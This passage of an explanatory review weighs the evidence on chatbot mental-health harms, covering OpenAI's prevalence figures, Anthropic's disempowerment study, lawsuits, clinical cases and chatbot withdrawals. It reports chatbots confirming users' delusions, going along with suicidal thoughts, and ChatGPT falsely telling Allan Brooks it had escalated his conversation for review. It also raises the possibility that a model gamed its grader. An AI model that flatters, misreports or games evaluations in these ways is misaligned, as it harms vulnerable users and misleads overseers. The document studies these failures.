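The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers hints and suicidal thoughts.

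Some people appear in more than one row, so the total could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions of people" a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, which is right only if few people show both.

The article's title also suggests that chatbots caused the crisis, which these figures cannot show. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan counts the same whether the reply persuades them to call a helpline or makes matters worse. Many of these people were presumably ill or unhappy before they used ChatGPT. Nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but the estimate does not show whether the people who did would have been better off without it.

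To judge whether 0.15% is high, researchers would need to know how common suicidal planning is among similar people in any given week. Suppose 1% of adults plan suicide at some point in a year, and each such period lasts four weeks. A four-week period usually touches five calendar weeks, so about 0.1% of adults (1% × 5/52) would be planning suicide at some point in any given week. If ChatGPT's users resembled other adults and all of them mentioned their plans, OpenAI would find a rate of about 0.1% even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a figure near 0.15% could reflect distress that users would have had without the chatbot.

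### Why rare problems are hard to count

Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 have signs and the detector catches 630. It also flags 9,993 of the other 999,300, so only about 6% of the 10,623 people flagged are real cases. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are very accurate.

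A company that simply reported the share of people flagged would publish 1.06%, about 15 times the true rate. It can correct the estimate if it knows how often the detector errs:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here p is the true rate, q the share of users flagged, r the share of real cases caught, and f the share of other users wrongly flagged. With the numbers above, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.07%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the detector wrongly flags 1.05% of other users and the company believes it is 1%, the formula gives 0.13%, almost double the true rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a great deal, but in its post the company does not give either of the detector's error rates or say whether it corrected for them.

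The published figures suggest that the flags are not just random mistakes. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were scattered at random, they would come from about 0.26% of users. OpenAI found such signs in only 0.07% of users, so flagged users must have averaged around four such messages each (or anywhere from two to six, since 0.01% is a rounded figure). Messages from people in real trouble would cluster like this, but so would messages in a novelist's conversation about a deluded narrator, which a classifier might mistake for signs of psychosis.

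False alarms are an even bigger problem when a company wants to act on each flag. Among 800 million users, the detector in the example would flag 8.5 million people a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 700,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 18,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's review team as a tiny group that cannot keep up. Raising the detector's threshold for flagging would give reviewers less to read, but it would also miss more people in danger.

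### Fewer bad replies, more users

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, gave better replies in these conversations. More than 170 clinicians had helped, including by writing ideal answers and rating replies. In live use, replies that did not meet the company's guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance.

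In the formula for expected harm, a 65% fall in the error rate can outweigh a lot of growth in the number of users. If the number of users rises by half and nothing else changes, the total number of failures is 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525, or about 53% of the old level. The number of users would have to grow almost threefold (1/0.35) to bring the total back to where it was. OpenAI's weekly users rose by half in the following year, from 800 million to 1.2 billion.

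OpenAI did not publish its initial failure rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of replies or from 1% to 0.35%, so the number of people who still received a bad reply is unknown. A failure could also range from a clumsy sentence to a dangerous one.

The size of the improvement depends on who did the grading. OpenAI also tested the new model on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

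| Topic | Fewer bad replies, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies, rated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mental illness | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The automatic ratings imply that bad replies fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, larger drops than the clinicians found on each topic. Part of the difference arises because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automatic tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. But OpenAI used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to grade it, so the model may have improved more at scoring well than at helping people. The clinicians are a more independent check, although two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

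### What OpenAI has published since

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that the next everyday model did slightly worse on the difficult test conversations. The share of acceptable replies fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance. Unacceptable replies about doubled on the first test and quadrupled on the second, though the new model still did far better than the August version. Early tests with real users pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI cautioned that these results had "wide error bars".

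In 2026 OpenAI wrote several more times about distressed users but published no new estimates of their number. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need support. If the October shares still held with 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The shares may well have changed, since newer users could differ from older ones.

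OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now uses warning signs from earlier conversations to detect danger. A question about medicine doses may look harmless unless the same person wrote about wanting to die the day before. A separate model writes short notes on such signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats the user later.

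In July, before releasing its new model, OpenAI forecast in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that replies breaking its mental-health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. To make the forecast, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had the new model write another one and graded it automatically. At the 2.6 billion messages a day that users sent in June 2025, 0.02% would be about 520,000 replies a day. Some of these would never reach users, because the forecast leaves out safeguards that can block a reply after the model writes it.

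The new rate does not fit easily with the October estimates, because it would make bad mental-health replies more common than messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, which were estimated at 0.01%. The later category is probably wider, since OpenAI's mental-health tests also cover isolated delusions. The automatic grader may also have made many mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour. The forecast fall could also be due to chance, because the company tested several categories and accepted any change that would occur by luck less than one time in ten.

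A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on updated models for ChatGPT, reported that the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the model then in use to 90.1% with the new one. Bad replies therefore tripled on this deliberately hard test. OpenAI saw no such increase in live tests, released the model and promised to investigate the difference. A live test can easily miss a change in something so rare. If 0.02% of replies are bad, a test of 100,000 replies would contain about 20 bad ones, and even a 50% increase, to 30, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

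### Claude conversations that could mislead people

The paper by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm, because it examines how the chatbot's replies might affect the user. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth above nature when they don't really hold that view, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

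The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had harmful intentions. A larger model then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest, from "none" to "severe". The ratings measure potential rather than actual disempowerment because a conversation seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did next.

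| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | about 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | about 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | about 270 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgements or actions were rarer still, but each kind made up at least one in 10,000. The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of people who show signs of illness, so their closeness is a coincidence.

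The false belief usually came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it, and Claude did. In one group of conversations, Claude gave answers such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to people who thought that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were secretly watching them, and their theories grew over dozens of messages. In another group, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Some people who sent them regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

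Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, followed by society and culture, and health, at about 5% each. Conversations about software had a much lower rate but made up about 40% of the total. A product with a smaller share of programmers among its users could therefore have a higher overall rate than Claude, even if it gave the same replies.

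To look at changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but the researchers do not know whether the new models caused the increase. Different people may have begun to submit ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. A shift in topics could also raise the overall rate. For example, if the rate was 8% in personal conversations and 1% in all others, and personal conversations grew from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate would rise by about a quarter without any change in the model.

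Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People in the trial by Cheng and colleagues likewise preferred a chatbot that took their side. Only some users rate conversations, and they do so before they know how the advice turns out. Sharma and colleagues also used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, so developers cannot rely on such a model to eliminate disempowering replies.

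The checks on the classifier were fairly lenient. Its rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would pass this test for every conversation except the severe ones. The severe category is also so small that rare mistakes matter. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe. The researchers consider their figures for actual disempowerment a lower bound, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. That is plausible, but false alarms inflate the figures.

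The study covers individual conversations, so its link to gradual disempowerment (the loss of human influence over society) has been argued but not measured.

### Accounts closed for misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish occasional reports on accounts they have closed because people used them to harm others. The cases typically involve fraud, hacking or covert political propaganda. The reports show that such misuse happens, and often how, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because a company can only describe the people it caught.

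Counts of closed accounts or blocked requests depend heavily on how hard a company looks for misuse. The July system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This could happen even if the number of hackers stayed the same, and OpenAI says the safeguards can also hinder harmless users.

A company also finds mainly the problems it searches for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most*, published after the launch of GPT-5, that it may report imminent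 threats of serious violence against others to the police, but that it did not report people at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy. Police records would therefore not show how many people at risk of self-harm the company had found.

Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate of the total. Suppose a company's software finds 200 accounts used for fraud, tips from banks lead to 100, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The software has found a fifth of the accounts the banks knew about. If it finds a fifth of all such accounts, there are about 1,000, and the company has caught 280 of them. The true number is higher if both methods tend to catch the same easy-to-detect accounts.

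### Who can check the figures

OpenAI decided what counts as distress, built the detector, graded the replies and chose when to publish. Georgetown Law (2025) pointed out that the October post does not describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, and that it is unclear how independent the clinicians are. OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable. The company has an interest in low numbers, but it published these voluntarily, including the unflattering figure of a million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. The greater danger may be that a company publishes figures only when it has good news about the replies.

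A company can also be slow to act on what it finds. After OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavy ChatGPT users, safety researchers proposed reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to a Khaleej Times article, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the proposal until months later, after reports of severe effects had appeared.

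Outsiders can test the product, and the same MIT lab found that the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. This supports OpenAI's claim of improvement, though the lab had worked with the company before. But Common Sense Media found failures in five areas in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). In the same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's alerts to parents had not worked.

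Such tests show what happens when somebody sends a particular message, but not how often real teenagers send one. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists facts that only OpenAI has, such as how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

Public conversations can partly replace the private logs. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, had five recent models write new final replies, and compared the rates of bad behaviour in those replies with its best estimates for ChatGPT. The WildChat results were informative about the real rates, so independent researchers could run similar tests. But WildChat's users were not typical, and its older conversations may not resemble what people write now.

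*GPT-5.6*, an online commentary on OpenAI's system card, suggests that AI companies should test each other's models. That would make scores easier to interpret, because OpenAI's new results often can't be compared with its old ones after it changes its methods. Governments can go further and demand internal records. Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety as it prepared to go public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

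An auditor with access to the logs could estimate what share of flags are false alarms, to within about five percentage points, by reading the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the earlier example, the detector misses 70 people among the nearly 990,000 it does not flag, so an auditor who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would probably find one missed case or none. Finding 20 would require reading the private conversations of more than 280,000 people, nearly all of whom had shown no sign of trouble.

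## Case reports and lawsuits

By 1 December 2026, one judge in San Francisco had 33 lawsuits before him from people who say ChatGPT harmed them or a relative, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lawsuits and psychiatrists' case reports provide the most detailed evidence of severe harm, because they often include the conversations. In some of these conversations, chatbots went along with people's suicidal thoughts and delusions, in a few cases for weeks. This evidence does not show how common that is, or whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

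### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two children, had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. He had already been very anxious about climate change. His widow showed the newspaper messages in which the chatbot, named Eliza, claimed that he loved it more than his wife and wrote that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. His widow believes he would still be alive without these conversations.

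Chai told the news site Vice that it had since added a notice telling users where to get help. Vice's reporters tested the app and still got harmful replies about suicide. Their test makes the widow's account of the product more credible, but the public knows about the man only through her and the messages she chose to share.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product to teenagers and that her son's intimate conversations with the characters led to his death.

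According to excerpts in the New York Times, one character told him not to talk that way when he mentioned suicide. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character urged him to. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) states as fact that a chatbot encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses, but no court ruled on this. The last messages did not mention death, so the model may have just been continuing a love scene. Even if so, it failed to connect them with his earlier mention of suicide. OpenAI later tried to prevent this kind of failure in ChatGPT with notes on warning signs.

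Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She wrote that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she allowed product claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was narrower than the title of one commentary, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), suggests. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law pointed out that Google and Character.AI's founders also remained in the case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Sewell's death.

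Character.AI agreed to settle this and similar cases in January 2026, according to AI Productivity, so no jury heard the evidence. In October the company entered bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him instructions for harming himself. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

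OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

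Both sides' main facts could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do great damage in other messages, so we can't rule out harm by counting its good replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they also made him one of the users for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

### Three weeks of imaginary mathematics

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times obtained his conversation with ChatGPT, which began with a question about pi and lasted 300 hours over 21 days. According to the newspaper, he had no history of mental illness. ChatGPT told him that his ideas could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. He asked more than 50 times whether any of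 it was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which rated it almost certainly false.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the conversation with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, one classifier flagged over 85% for unwavering agreement. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT claimed to have passed the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

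The evidence of what happened is unusually strong in this case because outsiders have read the conversation. The content of the delusion came largely from the chatbot. The conversation can't show whether Brooks would have had some other crisis that spring. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the product's design had harmed him. OpenAI told the New York Times that it was working to improve how its models behave in such conversations.

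### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI, including those of Brooks and the Raine family, proceed together. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported this and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The plaintiffs' original motion listed eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

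The number of lawsuits had reached 33 by December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about ancient philosophy and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. If the conversations match his account, serious failures continued after October 2025, when OpenAI reported far fewer bad replies about suicide. A single case doesn't rule out that such failures had become rarer.

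These cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiffs in *Raine* argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside this rule. The families could still try to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

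Florida sued as well in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the states' main charge as unfounded claims of safety. Proving that a company misled the public may be easier than proving that its chatbot caused a particular death, so a win for the states would not settle the families' claims.

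### Delusions in the clinical literature

Psychiatrists have published few detailed cases, and they have found them in very different ways. In 2025, a team led from King's College London collected 17 cases of delusion during heavy chatbot use, mostly from news reports. Several people believed that they had a spiritual mission, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. Reporters choose striking stories and can seldom see medical records, so the collection is useful for describing patterns but not for measuring how common they are.

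Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 patients that year who needed hospital care for psychosis involving chatbots. He did not consider the chatbot the only cause, and also cited factors such as lost sleep and drug use. His patients had at least been medically examined, but one doctor's count in a city with many technology workers is a poor guide to how common such cases are elsewhere.

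Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a single patient in more detail and had access to her chat logs. She was a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital, went back to using the chatbot heavily, and became delusional again three months later. When a problem returns after a patient resumes a drug, that is fairly good evidence that the drug caused it, and the same reasoning applies to the chatbot. But she was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept little before both episodes, and either could have contributed.

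A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more systematically for cases in the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The team found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. It also found patients who seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot for company or to understand their illness. The team could find only cases where a clinician had noted the patient's chatbot use, so it probably missed some affected patients. Some of the 38 may also not have been harmed by a chatbot, since it's impossible to establish from the notes that chatbot use made anyone worse.

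A 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, covers a wider range of severe outcomes. It links emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment", worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. It also mentions short-term relief from loneliness. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports the paper under a headline that says chatbots appear to be causing serious harm. However, the paper draws on existing research, so it adds no new cases.

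### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

Psychiatrists and the plaintiffs' lawyers propose much the same mechanism. A chatbot agrees with the user, remembers what the user has said, and is available at any hour. Each of these could make a false belief harder to give up.

1. A person mentions an unusual idea, and the chatbot agrees and adds convincing detail.
2. The detail becomes part of the conversation or the chatbot's stored memory, so later replies build on it.
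3. The person asks for confirmation and gets it, perhaps dozens of times.
4. The conversation continues late into the night. The person sleeps less, which can itself bring on mania or psychosis, and sees fewer people who might object.

The third step can mislead even a careful reasoner who overestimates how independent the replies are. Suppose someone thinks a theory has a one-in-1,000 chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If the replies were independent, ten agreeing ones would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise the chance to about 50%. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, the ten replies provide no evidence and the chance is still one in 1,000. Gemini's answer was more useful to Brooks than another one from ChatGPT would have been, because Gemini had not taken part in the conversation.

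Some of these steps are supported by stronger kinds of evidence, such as the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues and the tests of emotional conversations by Lu and colleagues. No trial has followed people through the whole sequence to a delusion, and running one would be unethical.

People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television, so a person with delusions about ChatGPT may have an illness that the chatbot did not cause. This is a good reason not to attribute every such case to a chatbot. It is less convincing when the conversation shows that the chatbot introduced the belief and defended it against the person's doubts, which a radio cannot do.

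### What a case can prove

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that something never happens. If OpenAI said that ChatGPT always corrects a user's delusions, the Brooks conversation would disprove it. Cases also show the order of events. A survey can record that a person is lonely and uses a chatbot heavily, while a conversation log can show whether the chatbot suggested calling a friend or discouraged it.

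Lawsuits can also uncover documents that no researcher could get, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails, test results and records of what a company's software detected. The families suing OpenAI say it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", according to AI Productivity. If the documents support this, they would be evidence about a decision that affected every user of that model. But a settlement can keep such documents from the public, and each side quotes the passages that help it.

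Proof in court differs from proof in science. In a California civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. There can be other causes, so a jury could reasonably hold a company responsible for the death of someone who was already ill. A health service couldn't use that verdict to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause, because it would apply only to that person.

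The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm. A case reaches court only if the family finds the conversation, suspects the chatbot, finds a lawyer and feels able to go through a lawsuit. Some cases where a chatbot did harm will therefore never reach court. In other cases, a family may blame a chatbot that made no difference. A rise from 12 cases to 33 could reflect more harm, more publicity or lawyers' growing experience.

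### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, and published the results in 2024. Thirty of them, about 3%, said Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts, some without being asked directly.

These accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the families'. The students could not know what they would have done without Replika, and the study had no comparison group. It included only people who had kept using the app, so it would have missed anyone who quit after a bad experience and anyone who had died. The answers date from late 2021, when Replika relied partly on scripted conversations, so the result may not hold for a current chatbot that generates nearly all of its replies.

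The survey shows that counting only lawsuits leaves out possible benefits, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. But it would also be wrong to estimate lives saved by multiplying the 3% by all users of companion apps, because the students were very lonely and a person who stops short of acting on a suicidal thought would not necessarily have died otherwise.

### Deaths above the base rate

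Chatbots have more than a billion users, so some people will die by suicide soon after using one even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. The World Health Organization puts the suicide rate at roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in a year, or about 2,100 a week.

To find the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to estimate the difference from that number:

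E = N × b × (R − 1)

Here E is the number of extra deaths a year, N the number of users, b the base rate, and R the risk with chatbots divided by the risk without them. The 33 lawsuits are consistent with chatbots raising the risk by 1% (R = 1.01), which would mean about 1,080 extra deaths a year, or lowering it by 1% (R = 0.99), which would mean about 1,080 fewer.

The same reasoning applies to delusions. Pooled studies find about 27 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 adults a year. At that rate, over 6,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would become ill for the first time in any given week even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen published cases are far too few to reveal an increase. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts that Kashmir Hill, who reported on several of these cases for the New York Times, asked in June 2025 how widespread the problem was. OpenAI published its estimate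 for psychosis and mania four months later, but that estimate counts signs of illness whatever their cause.

National statistics would probably reveal a very large effect, but not one of 1%, because suicide rates often change by more than that from year to year for other reasons. A better study would compare suicides among chatbot users and similar non-users. It would need to follow about 270,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, and about 18 million in each to have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase. Researchers could use smaller groups if they studied people already at high risk, such as patients who had recently left a psychiatric hospital, but they would still have to account for selection, as in the observational studies of well-being.

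If chatbots caused 1,000 deaths a year and prevented 1,000 others, even a perfect estimate of excess deaths would be zero. Developers could still save lives by finding out which replies caused the harm, but they would need to read individual conversations to do that.

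## What happens when chatbots are changed or taken away

If people depend on a chatbot, losing it should leave them worse off. Since 2023, companies and regulators have changed or withdrawn popular chatbots several times, and researchers have paid users to go without them. Some attached users grieved when a chatbot was changed or withdrawn. But in the largest trial, regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and their mood did not worsen. In August 2025, protests led OpenAI to bring back its GPT-4o model, which raised the worry that users' attachment could keep a faulty system in use. OpenAI retired the model six months later.

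### Replika after February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It removed erotic role play for users everywhere without telling them first, and chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February switch back to the old version.

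*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to measure the tone of 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit.

| Average per day | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise at the same time in 2022 or after a different update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the change. The researchers describe the reaction as mourning and worse mental health, but the tone of a post is a poor measure of either. Only 3,784 people wrote the posts, when Replika had about two million users, and upset users have more reason to post than contented ones.

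The team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, they gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing Replika, so Replika stood out more for expected grief than for expected disappointment. The respondents took part through the company's official channels, where devoted users gather.

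In 2022, before the removal, Laestadius and colleagues warned that people could rely on a companion chatbot for emotional stability and suffer if it changed. De Freitas and colleagues object that such work was anecdotal and could not rule out that people with existing troubles were more likely to choose the app. Their own data are stronger evidence that the company's decision upset people, but don't show how long the distress lasted or whether it affected the rest of users' lives.

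### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The same regulator blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block to test whether programmers had come to need the chatbot. They compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered.

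The 50% drop applies only to releases of finished software by people who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of them made a release on a given day, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points. This was the only significant result among eight comparisons, which also covered other kinds of activity and people who listed no organisation. If the block had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold.

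A year later, the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and reached a very different conclusion. Less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

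ChatGPT's mistakes could explain why beginners did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners are probably worse than experts at spotting such errors.

The block was also easy to get around. Italians increased their use of software that hides a user's location, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working. The second paper covers only four working days of the block, four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have built their work around it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI wrote about 90% of code changes by 2026.

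### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 Americans to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

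Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tested ordinary use, whereas most earlier research on loneliness was about companionship.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days instead of one, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
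|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general well-being did not change significantly, either during the trial or two weeks later. At the later check, people who had abstained for two weeks felt somewhat more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure.

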